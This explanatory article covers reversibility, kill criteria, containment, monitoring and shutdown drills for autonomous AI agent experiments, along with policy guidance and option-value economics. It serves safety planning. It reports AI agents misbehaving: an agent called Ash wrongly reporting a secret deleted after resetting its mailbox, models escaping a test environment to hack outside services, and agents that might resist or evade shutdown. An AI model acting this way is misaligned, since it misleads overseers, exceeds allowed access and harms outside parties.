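# Reversibility and stopping criteria in experiments with autonomous AI agents

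## What stopping and undoing an agent experiment involve

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. In an agent experiment, researchers let an agent act so they can learn how it behaves or what it can do. Common advice is to make the experiment easy to stop, make its effects easy to undo, and decide beforehand what will end it. Reversibility here means how far people can return the affected systems to their state before the agent acted. A stopping criterion, sometimes called a kill criterion, is a condition set before the experiment that ends or suspends it if met.

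### How one instruction becomes many actions

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot send an email or delete a file, so it relies on surrounding software that engineers call the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University technology report, defines the harness by four functions: it mediates between the model's output and external action, keeps state between model calls, constrains which actions go through, and holds memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model.

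The meaning of "harness" varies, even within Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools separately. *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the tools and the loop that keeps calling the model. The wider sense suits the question of stopping better, because stopping an agent means halting whatever carries out its actions.

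An agent's tools are the programs and services it can use, such as a web browser or a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Its credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let it into accounts. In most current agents, memory is a set of ordinary files where the agent saves notes, which the harness later feeds back to the model.

Suppose a research group gives an agent a mailbox, a shell on a rented machine and a 200-dollar budget for two weeks. To see how it handles an open-ended job, somebody types one sentence asking it to organise a small public lecture online. The harness puts that sentence into a block of text with a list of the available tools and any saved notes, and passes the block to the model. The model returns text containing a request for a web search in a fixed format. The harness checks the request against any permissions the group has set,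 runs the search, adds the results to the block and calls the model again. A few hundred turns later, without the group approving any of these steps, the agent has listed possible speakers and guests, written to thirty of them, bought a web address for 12 dollars, and left a small program on the rented machine that emails a reminder every morning to anyone who hasn't replied.

The example is invented, but a real study resembled it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with a handful of agents for two weeks. Each agent ran on its own rented virtual machine, and the agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shell access. They could edit their own memory files and operating instructions. By default, the harness woke each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention. But scheduled tasks often failed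 to run, and humans prompted most of what the agents did, so the agents were independently active for much less than two weeks.

How much an agent can do and how long it runs unattended are separate settings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* contrasts an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The invented lecture organiser has wide access and almost no supervision, so it needs the most thought about stopping.

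### Containing, stopping and undoing

Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, such as by isolating its machine, blocking its network or restricting its credentials. Stopping an agent means preventing all its further actions, including those of any processes or other agents it has started. Undoing, or rolling back, means returning the affected systems to their earlier state. Where no exact undo exists, people use a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund after a payment or a correction after a mistaken email. Any one of these can work while the others fail, though discussions of AI safety often treat them as one thing under a phrase like "keeping control".

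On the fourth day, for example, someone in the group might read the agent's outbox and find that its thirty invitations list a well-known university as co-host, though the university has never heard of the lecture.

Containment has held, since the agent stayed on the machine the group rented for it and never touched the group's own computers. But the false claim went out through the mailbox, which the group had deliberately let the agent use. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a more serious version of this gap, in which an agent barred from some action could email a person and talk them into taking it. The paper suggests confining the agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels. That helps only if the monitor can recognise a bad message.

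The group shuts down the harness, and the model receives no more calls. Thirty reminders still go out the next morning, because the small program on the rented machine needs neither the model nor the harness to run. By the definition above, the group has not yet stopped the agent. Shavit and colleagues want a user to be able to end every sub-agent that an agent has launched, and they distinguish withdrawing a single power, such as access to financial credentials, from ending the agent altogether. In the example, changing the mailbox password would stop the reminders at once, and switching off the rented machine would end the program itself. Larger systems spread over many computers. "There's no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so companies are experimenting with several layers of stops.

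After stopping the agent, the group can repair some of what it did. If the group copied the rented machine's disk on day one, it can restore that copy, which removes the reminder program and the guest list but leaves the invitations in thirty inboxes. The group can write to everyone with a correction, though some recipients may have already passed the news on. If the group deletes the whole mail account in its hurry to stop the agent, it loses the easiest way to reach the people it misled.

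An undo can also succeed when the agent has not been stopped or contained. If someone corrects a false line on the lecture's web page while the agent is still running, the correction works, but the agent may write the line back an hour later. If the agent finds an old password, gets into the group's shared drive and renames a folder, containment has failed, but a quick stop and a backup can reverse the damage. *GoEX* (2024), a proposed system for executing actions that language models generate, also separates these functions, offering undo and "damage confinement" as two mechanisms. Its premise is that people could check an action after it has run and reverse it if necessary, which is safe only if one of the two mechanisms covers the action.

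Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user turning off an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has already sent two invitations. The two invitees now expect a meeting that nobody is organising. Shavit and colleagues propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the invitees the meeting may not happen. They concede that this gets harder as the chain of actions grows more complex, and that a decent fallback may itself need an agent to carry it out.

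### The agent's state and the state of the world

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) explain why restoring a disk works cleanly and repairing a mailing does not. They divide an agent's state into two parts. The internal, or epistemic, part is the text the model works from: instructions, past outputs and results of earlier actions. It is data, so the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. The other part, the world state, is every change the agent's actions have made to its surroundings, and people can roll that back only in part. How far depends on the action, and Zhai and colleagues place a sent email among those that people can only compensate for. They leave spent computing and elapsed time out of this division because nobody can recover either.

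This is more a definition than a finding, and it holds as long as the harness can reach the internal state. Memory files are a partial exception. They sit on the rented machine's disk, so the group can restore them if it kept a copy, but an agent restarted without that step picks up its old notes, including any mistakes in them. Shavit and colleagues describe a harder case, where an agent stores information somewhere on the internet and retrieves it in a later session. Those notes are outside the agent's internal state, so cutting back the model's text doesn't remove them.

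Rolling back only the agent's internal state can make it repeat actions. Suppose the group rewinds the lecture organiser to the moment before it wrote to the guests. Its working text no longer mentions the invitations, but the guests still have them, so the agent will probably send them all again. Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures of long-running agents. The engineering solution is to build tools so that running a step twice has the same effect as running it once. The mailbox tool, for example, could check the sent folder before sending each message.

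An episode in *Agents of Chaos* shows that an attempted undo can fail to change the intended part of the world state and damage another part. A researcher who was not the agent's owner gave the agent, named Ash, a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It explored alternatives, proposed resetting its entire local mail set-up, and did so after she approved twice. Ash then reported that the secret had been deleted, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had destroyed Ash's own access to the mail, and the owner had to reinstall the set-up by hand.

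Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The case does show why researchers need to inspect the affected system after an undo: an agent's report that it has deleted something is only more text from the model and doesn't confirm the deletion.

### Hard limits and judgement-based stops

A hard limit is a stopping criterion that software measures and enforces. The 200-dollar budget is a hard limit only if software halts the agent when spending reaches it. If the figure appears only in the instruction ("spend no more than 200 dollars"), the model reads it but nothing enforces it. If the payment card declines every purchase beyond 200 dollars but the agent can still send email, the cap is containment.

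Limits of this type are common because they are easy to set and require no understanding of what the agent is doing. Liu found a cap on the number of turns in every harness he reviewed. Without one, an agent can keep repeating itself until the budget runs out. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents "time out" at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises them. They also raise the possibility of automatic shutdowns when a risk indicator crosses a set level, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too far.

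None of these would have caught the false co-host, because a lie in an email costs nothing and takes one turn. To catch it, the group needs a judgement-based stop, which a person may call because something seems wrong, without having to prove harm. "If anything feels uncomfortable, shut it down" is one such rule. It may look vague, but it settles before the run begins that discomfort is reason enough to stop and that nobody has to win an argument first. The rule still depends on someone checking the agent's work. The lecture agent runs through the night, so the rule has no effect until somebody opens the outbox.

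Some designs try to fill that gap with a second model. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that reads each action an agent proposes on the internet or the file system, just before the harness executes it, and scores its safety from 0 to 100. Any score below a preset threshold halts the test. Software enforces the threshold as a hard limit, but the score is a language model's judgment. On a test set that included hand-written unsafe and off-task outputs, the monitor caught 98.3% of those outputs. Of its alarms, 82.1% were correct, so nearly one in five would have interrupted a harmless action. The monitor ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that has long been superseded, so the figures are best read as an early demonstration that the method can work.

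### Why an experiment differs from ordinary use

Much of this applies to anyone who uses an agent. Someone who asks one to file travel expenses also wants to be able to stop it, but they know roughly what a good result looks like and hope for no surprises. An experimenter, by contrast, runs the agent because its behaviour is unknown. Shapira and colleagues even invited participants to try to break the agents, with no restrictions on tool use, so a serious failure counted as a result.

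An agent that produces no unsafe outputs in a trial run may still produce some later. Before building their monitor, Naihin and colleagues read 100 random outputs from an agent called AutoGPT and found one that was off-task and none that was unsafe. Zero in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, an agent that produces 300 outputs over two weeks would be expected to produce nine unsafe ones. Naihin and colleagues add that the open internet is an unbounded and changing environment, so nobody can list the risks beforehand. They therefore focus first on preventing harms that can't be undone.

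The other difference concerns people outside the experiment. The participants in *Agents of Chaos* had volunteered, but Ash published a post about the deleted password on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an agent from outside the study then put Ash on a public list of "arrests". That effect outside the study was harmless, but a far more serious one came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a controlled test environment. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and of four other unnamed services.

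Neither those five nor the thirty people who receive the lecture invitation agreed to take part in a test. A volunteer can withdraw from a study, but someone who gets an email from an agent may not know that an experiment exists or whom to ask to end it. The group that started the run is therefore responsible for noticing trouble and stopping the run.

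## What research guides, company policies and laws ask for

A research group planning something like the lecture experiment can draw on advice from AI developers, academics and governments, most of it voluntary. The advice differs on who must be able to stop an agent, which of its actions people must be able to undo, whether stopping criteria must be set before the run, and whether anyone must check that the stop works.

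### Two papers from 2023

Naihin and colleagues, who built the monitor that scores each proposed action, took the 1975 Asilomar declaration as their model. In it, the pioneers of recombinant DNA matched the strictness of containment to the level of biological hazard, at a time when nobody knew how dangerous the new molecules might be. Naihin and colleagues saw agents on the open internet as a similar case and looked for a way to test them safely despite the uncertainty.

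Naihin and colleagues had 29 test tasks for AutoGPT, from fixing a typo in a program to building an interactive web page, and developers might run them after every change to the code. In an evaluation earlier that year, Kinniment and colleagues had kept people involved at every step, which is too slow for daily automated tests. Naihin and colleagues therefore set out the expected and permitted actions for each task in advance, used software to stop tests, and had people review suspicious cases afterwards.

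The framework aims to block irreversible harm and has no way to undo harm once it occurs. It defines harm by the three standard concerns of information security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data without permission) and availability (systems keep working). The invitation with the false co-host leaks nothing, changes no file and takes no system offline. It isn't off-task either, so a monitor built on these definitions could easily let it through.

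The monitor's test scores also depend heavily on how Naihin and colleagues built the test. They replaced 30% of the ordinary outputs with bad ones from a small hand-written set. In 1,000 outputs from this mix, the monitor catches 295 of the 300 bad ones and raises about 64 false alarms on the 700 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of roughly 9%. But only one of the 100 real outputs they sampled was bad. If 1% of outputs are bad, the monitor would raise about ten correct alarms and 91 false ones per 1,000 outputs. Around nine in ten alarms would be wrong, and every alarm halts the test. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad a missed action would be. Naihin and colleagues note that misses and false alarms should not count equally in many tests, although they weighted the two equally when tuning their own monitor.

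Shavit and colleagues' white paper for OpenAI is about agents in ordinary use, but its rules carry over to experiments. In the paper, when a person should check an action depends partly on how easily it can be reversed. The user should approve beforehand any decision that is too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large financial transfer that nobody can reverse. For everything else, a log that the user reads later may be enough, but those actions should be easier to undo than the ones that need approval.

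In the lecture experiment, the agent could edit a draft web page freely and log the changes, while the thirty invitations would wait for someone's approval. The rule is simple to apply if the group knows which actions it can reverse and for how long. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The purchase was reversible only for a while, so a log that nobody read until the following week would have been the wrong check.

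A person who must approve many of an agent's actions has to decide quickly and may stop thinking about each one. Shavit and colleagues raise minimum review times as a possible remedy but leave the question open.

They add that the agent must be unable to interfere when the user shuts it down. If the user can't or won't shut it down, they propose the company that operates the agent system and the owner of the hardware it runs on as back-ups. Either might bear some responsibility for serious harm that it could have halted. To serve as back-ups, both would need to know roughly which agents they are running, which creates a privacy problem.

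The practices OpenAI published allow for cases where a shutdown does more harm than good, such as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. They don't settle when an outsider has the right to have somebody else's agent stopped, a question the thirty invited guests would ask. They also don't call for rehearsing the stop. OpenAI offered the practices as a basis for discussion and lists unsolved problems for most of them.

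### Proposals for AI research and AI experiments

By 2025 some of the attention had moved to agents that do an AI company's own research. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report what came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. They recommend that developers

- understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do much of the work;
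- detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs;
- tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks that come from AI-accelerated research;
- secure critical software against theft, including theft by AI systems.

To handle misused computing power, Clymer and colleagues say developers should have an incident response plan for restricting an agent's access when they detect suspicious activity and, if necessary, shutting the agent down. They are less specific than Shavit and colleagues about who may act, but stricter about the agent. They want safeguards to withstand agents that deliberately try to subvert them, unless developers have strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

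Clymer and colleagues also define two thresholds by which safeguards should already exist, and call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company crosses one of them when doing without agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The other concerns agents that could rapidly improve AI systems to the point of catastrophic capability, with little computing power and little human help. A company that crosses either threshold without safeguards has missed a deadline, but the scheme doesn't require it to stop.

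None of the four recommendations concerns undoing an agent's actions. This is surprising because Clymer and colleagues worry about agents that compromise AI development in ways that are hard to notice and hard to reverse. If an agent falsifies a safety experiment, for instance, the damage spreads as researchers rely on the result. The recommendations rest on the participants' judgement and general agreement, not on trials of the measures. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) gives similarly general advice. It says developers should prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and do more research on how to contain AI systems.

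The rules for research on people suggest another arrangement. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board examines many studies with human participants before they begin, and it can demand changes or refuse approval. It can also require researchers to check the data as it comes in, to notice if the study is riskier than they predicted. Participants may leave the study at any time.

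Some AI safety researchers suggest adapting parts of this for experiments on AI systems, possibly as a voluntary policy. The aim would be to treat the systems well, in case they have interests that matter morally, and to keep open the possibility of honest bargains with them later. Software would monitor a model for signs of distress and alert people if these passed a certain level. Giving models a general right to refuse would hinder safety research, because a model that hides its aims has the most reason to refuse the experiments that would expose it.

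This would do little for people who receive a misleading email from an agent. But any agent experiment would benefit from making someone outside the research team responsible for the monitoring, because the team wants its results and so has a motive to explain away a warning sign.

### Government guidance in 2026

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to the newsletter TinyFish, the guidance tells organisations to expect unexpected behaviour while security practices and evaluation methods mature, and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

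That gives a group a reason to prefer a slower set-up that it can restore over a faster one that it can't. The guidance is for organisations that adopt agents, so it applies to experiments only by analogy. In its own announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) highlights limits on agents' access, layered defences, threat modelling and continuous monitoring. TinyFish concludes that the agencies want companies to design for recovery instead of correctness. This goes a little far, because recovery can't replace correctness when an agent is about to do something permanent.

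In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough to stop it, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. An emergency control may also have to restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and the machines that run its model. In the article's example, an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may leave that instruction in place, so somebody has to check whether the payment is still pending.

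The guidance that fits agent experiments most closely is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

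The agencies' definition of a "super intelligence" (SI) agent also covers ordinary AI agents such as the lecture organiser, although the term suggests a machine far beyond human ability. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so a small academic group would have to scale the practices down.

Operators need to do much of the work before the run. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should define the intended boundaries and scope of actions for each agent, give it only the access it needs, and use single-use infrastructure where possible. Single-use machines make part of undoing a run trivial, because the group can throw the machine away. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should do a structured risk assessment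 and start only when their organisation's leaders accept the risk.

The agencies also want policies for shutting an agent down when it acts in unintended ways, when its controls fail, and when its monitors go down or are tampered with. The last is the most demanding, because a monitor crash gives the operator grounds to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that the system blocks action by default when a safeguard breaks. Without such a rule, an agent can keep running when nobody would notice a problem. Each operator must still decide how much unintended activity justifies a shutdown.

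Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* describes an automatic cut-off for the agent involved in an incident. If the incident is serious enough, the operator should also suspend the training or testing of similar agents until it has strengthened its protections. Staff should then disable any passwords and keys the agent may have used, rebuild the affected environments from verified copies, and look for anything the agent left behind to regain access. In the lecture experiment, that search should find the reminder program.

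The recovery steps conflict with another of the practices, preserving evidence. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the affected environments as far as an investigation needs them. A group that wipes its rented machine within a minute won't know what ran on it. It is safer to cut off the machine's network access, revoke its credentials, copy the disk, and then rebuild.

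The October guidance includes many more layers of protection than Naihin and colleagues' framework. Naihin and colleagues assumed that the agent might run directly on a user's computer with full administrator rights and no isolation, and they relied on a single model to catch its mistakes. The October guidance starts with isolation. Clubic reports that monitoring should cover the model, its software, the host machine and the network, preferably with several monitoring models from different families, and that the agent should have no access to the monitoring tools or logs. The agencies also expect operators to test their own monitors and controls by attacking them. They allow AI systems to take part only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

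A stopped agent should stay stopped until the operator has checked that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work. The leadership must again be satisfied with the risk. How well these restart conditions work depends on the leadership's willingness to say no, which is presumably one reason the agencies also recommend independent auditors.

NIST, NSA and CISA introduce the term "SI control incident" for a significant action that no one instructed and that compromises the limits or safeguards the operator set. According to National Law Review, actions resulting from a prompt injection, a hidden instruction planted in material the agent reads, count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. This may make sense for classifying incidents later, but it would make a poor stopping criterion. Someone watching an agent send strange emails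 rarely knows whether the agent or an attacker is the cause, and should stop the agent either way.

It is also unclear whether the lecture agent's false claim about a co-host counts as a control incident. The agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example, but the group had authorised the agent to write to guests. One false line in a permitted email may or may not be a "significant" breach of an "implicit" policy. The group could remove the doubt by stating in the agent's scope, before the run, that it may not name partners who haven't confirmed.

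TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the guidance for addressing laboratories but not the organisations affected by their agents. Its author, who co-founded the security company Mitiga and has a commercial interest in the subject, writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. The criticism is slightly unfair, since one of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But this coordination begins after the laboratory has noticed something, so it gives little help to an outsider who notices first.

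More guidance is likely. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating the institute's general guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Testing the stop with a drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a stand-down drill, because a written shutdown policy can fail the first time anyone uses it. In the drill, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any systems and have stopped all activity. Until the agents pass this drill, they should get no system access. According to the article, agents must be tested as a team, because those that are supposed to work separately may not do so. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation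 exchanged messages through an unauthorised board.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a version that a small group could run in an afternoon. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notification that is waiting to go out and an account update in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks, without relying on the agent's dashboard, whether

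- the queued actions stopped;
- the agent's credentials no longer work;
- any tasks it had passed to other processes ended too;
- the logs show what happened.

The lecture group would have failed on the third point because of its reminder program. A rehearsal with a dummy guest list would have revealed this before any real guest received a reminder. After a failed drill, Tsipursky's scheme calls for repairing the controls before anyone gives the agent more permissions.

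For military systems, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* adds that people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action within the time the mission requires. A stop that takes ten minutes is fast enough for a web page draft but too slow for an email that leaves in one second. The article also calls for operators to show that they can continue essential work without the AI, so that nobody hesitates to stop it because too much depends on it.

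These opinion articles rely on argument. Their argument is fairly strong for ordinary technical faults, such as a forgotten queue or a password that still works, because a drill tests those parts directly. It is weaker for an agent that resists shutdown, because such an agent might comply when nothing is at stake. Passing a drill with harmless tasks therefore shows mainly that the shutdown mechanism works.

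### Bills, an executive order and binding duties

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia describes this as the ability to slow, suspend or shut down high-risk systems, which would allow measures milder than a full stop. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". Neither had become law when IT Brew described them that autumn.

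Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is nearly impossible, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. This doesn't seem to count against the House bill, which would require each developer to be able to halt only its own systems. His remark does identify a limit, because a company can stop the service it runs but not necessarily every copy of the model running elsewhere.

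Other objections are harder to dismiss. Shutting down a model could interrupt critical services that depend on it. When a company uses software with an agent inside, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer decides when to shut the agent down. Semafor points out that capable models might disable the switch or copy themselves elsewhere. Popovski thinks the idea of a big red button distracts organisations from limiting what agents can do. An organisation can do both, though, and limiting agents' access also makes a shutdown easier because there are fewer places to check afterwards.

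California took a slower approach. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts to recommend measures, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. Gulf News stresses that the order doesn't establish that a reliable universal shutdown mechanism exists. The call for independent checks still goes further than the reported outline of the House bill, which concerns the ability to stop.

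The legal duties mentioned in the October guidance concern reporting. The Vanguard USA notes that organisations must still meet requirements that already apply to them, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA, but that sharing details specific to AI agents is voluntary. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Such duties help others learn from a failure, but they begin too late for stopping the agent or undoing its actions to limit that failure.

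Across these documents, stopping agents gets far more attention than undoing their actions. Shavit and colleagues give the only rule for how reversible a particular action needs to be, and the October guidance gives the most concrete recovery steps, mostly for machines that the operator controls. A dash in the table means that the accounts cited above contain no demand on that point.

| Document and status | Who must be able to stop | What people must be able to undo | Criteria set beforehand? | Stop tested? |
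|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naihin and colleagues, 2023: research proposal | Monitoring software | Nothing; the monitor tries to block irreversible harm | Yes: permitted actions and a minimum safety score | Yes, on hand-written bad outputs |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023: company white paper | The user, with the system's operator and the hardware owner as back-ups | Actions that people review only afterwards | Partly: approval rules, time-outs and possible automatic triggers | No drill proposed |
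| Clymer and colleagues, 2025: expert recommendations | The developer | No recommendation | Partly: a response plan for suspicious activity, without set values | No drill, but safeguards must resist subversion |
| Joint guidance of May 2026, quoted by TinyFish: government advice | – | Reversibility comes before efficiency, as a general priority | – | – |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026: voluntary guidance | The operator, with an automatic cut-off | Affected environments, rebuilt from verified copies | Yes: shutdown policies for agent, control and monitor failures | Yes, before use and before a restart |
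| Stand-down drill, Homeland Security News Wire: opinion | The organisation using the agents | – | The order to stop is itself the trigger | Yes, with agents working as a team |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026: bill | The developer | – | – | – |
| California's order, September 2026: request for recommendations | – | – | – | Recommendations to cover independent checks |

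## Why the ability to stop and undo has value

The guidance above mostly assumes that a run people can stop and undo is better than one they can't. In the 1970s, economists studying when to build on wild land worked out a reason for this.

### Option value

Suppose a government can build on a piece of wild land now or later, and nobody can restore the land after construction. The government doesn't yet know how much people will value the wild land in twenty years. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting. If the government waits, it can still build after learning that few people care about the land, but if it builds now, it can't restore the land after learning that many do.

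More generally, a choice that people can reverse is worth more than an otherwise equal one they can't, if they will learn something that might change their minds. The difference is called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea applies wherever uncertainty, new information and irreversibility affect a decision.

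Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a version simple enough to work through by hand. Building now earns B at once. Later, the built-up land brings either a gain G, with probability p, or a loss L, with probability 1 − p. There are three cases to compare:

- A planner who builds now gets B + pG − (1 − p)L.
- A planner who waits, and learns which case holds before deciding, builds only in the good case and gets pG on average.
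- A planner who waits but learns nothing has to decide on the average, pG − (1 − p)L, and builds only if that is above zero.

Option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. If the average payoff is above zero, option value is (1 − p)L, the expected loss that learning lets the planner avoid. If the average payoff is below zero, option value is pG, the expected gain the planner would otherwise have missed. It is positive in both cases.

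If B is larger than (1 − p)L, the planner should still build now, even though the decision is final and better information is coming. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against adding option value to an analysis that already allows for later learning, because option value corrects analyses that use today's averages and ignore the chance to decide again.

*Metis AI* (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's idea to AI systems and argues that those built to maximise expected value will undervalue flexibility and commit too early. That would be true of a system that ignored later decisions, but maximising expected value doesn't itself cause the problem, because a system that correctly counted what it could learn and do later would already include option value. The paper relies on argument and doesn't test how often real agents undervalue flexibility.

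### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent run has a value of 10 if it turns out harmless and −100 if it turns out harmful, and the chance of harm is 15%. The run's expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the group should not start it.

Now the group adds monitoring, a way to stop the agent, and backups. These safeguards cost 2 per run and prevent the harm in 80% of harmful runs. The expected loss from harm falls from 15 to 3, so the run is worth 8.5 − 3 − 2 = 3.5 and is now worth doing, even though the agent hasn't changed.

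The calculation assumes that the group knows the chance of harm and that the harm has a fixed size. It also assumes that a harmful run the group catches in time yields no benefit and causes no loss beyond that of the safeguards. Finally, it assumes that the safeguards never interrupt a harmless run, which favors the safeguards because every false alarm could throw away a benefit of 10.

The result is most sensitive to c, the share of harmful runs that the safeguards catch. The expected value is 15c − 8.5.

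| Harmful runs caught in time | Expected value of the run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 |
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 0.5 |
| 40% | −2.5 |
| 20% | −5.5 |
| 0% | −8.5 |

Below about 57%, the group should again leave the run alone. In the bottom row, the group is worse off than it would be without safeguards, because it spent resources on them and they prevented nothing.

To contain a harmful run, someone or something has to notice the trouble early enough, and the stop or undo then has to work. A group that notices 90% of harmful runs in time and successfully stops or undoes 89% of those contains about 80% of all harmful runs.

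Fisher and Hanemann's formula gives an upper limit. If the group could learn for certain, before starting, whether a run would be harmful, it would start only the harmless ones and earn 8.5 on average. With the safeguards, it earns 3.5. Harmful runs that the safeguards fail to catch account for 3 of the difference, and using the safeguards accounts for the other 2.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave similar advice without relying on probabilities. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge thought societies face a dilemma with any new technology. They can change it easily early on, when they don't know what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose design was still easy to alter in 1908,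 when nobody could have foreseen air pollution from traffic. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but by then much else depended on the car.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake does little damage and that people can discover it and repair the damage quickly and cheaply.

He was writing about whole technologies over decades, so applying this to a two-week agent run is an analogy, though a fairly close one. In the first minutes of the lecture run, the group could have switched everything off without losing anything, but there was nothing to see yet. On day four the group could see the false co-host, but thirty people had already read about it.

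Some of Collingridge's more specific advice also applies to experiments with agents. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, say he preferred systems made of many small units to those made of a few large ones, because large units take longer to change and cost more to correct. They also report his advice to choose options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction will cost. For a research group, that might mean ten short runs, each with its own mailbox and machine, instead of one long run whose parts all depend on each other. The short runs would be less efficient and would miss some behaviour that appears only in a long run.

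Croy thinks the advice is incomplete. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. The worked example supports Croy's point. Safeguards that cost 2 and catch 80% of harmful runs pay for themselves only if the chance of harm is above 2.5%, so they waste money if the true chance is 1%.

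But the two possible errors differ greatly in size. At a 1% chance of harm, a group that adopts the safeguards loses 1.2 on average compared with running without them, while at 15%, a group that runs without them loses 10. A group that can't tell which case it faces has good reason to adopt them, as long as their burden is small compared with the harm. This requires only a rough forecast, which Croy himself thinks is usually possible. He points out that people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908. Anyone who gives an agent a mailbox can likewise foresee that it may send a false email, even if they can't guess which one.

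### Where the argument weakens

Option value depends on learning something in time to act on it. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to gather new information as its three requirements. If the harm is over before anyone could notice it, a stop button has no value against that harm, and the group is in the bottom row of the table.

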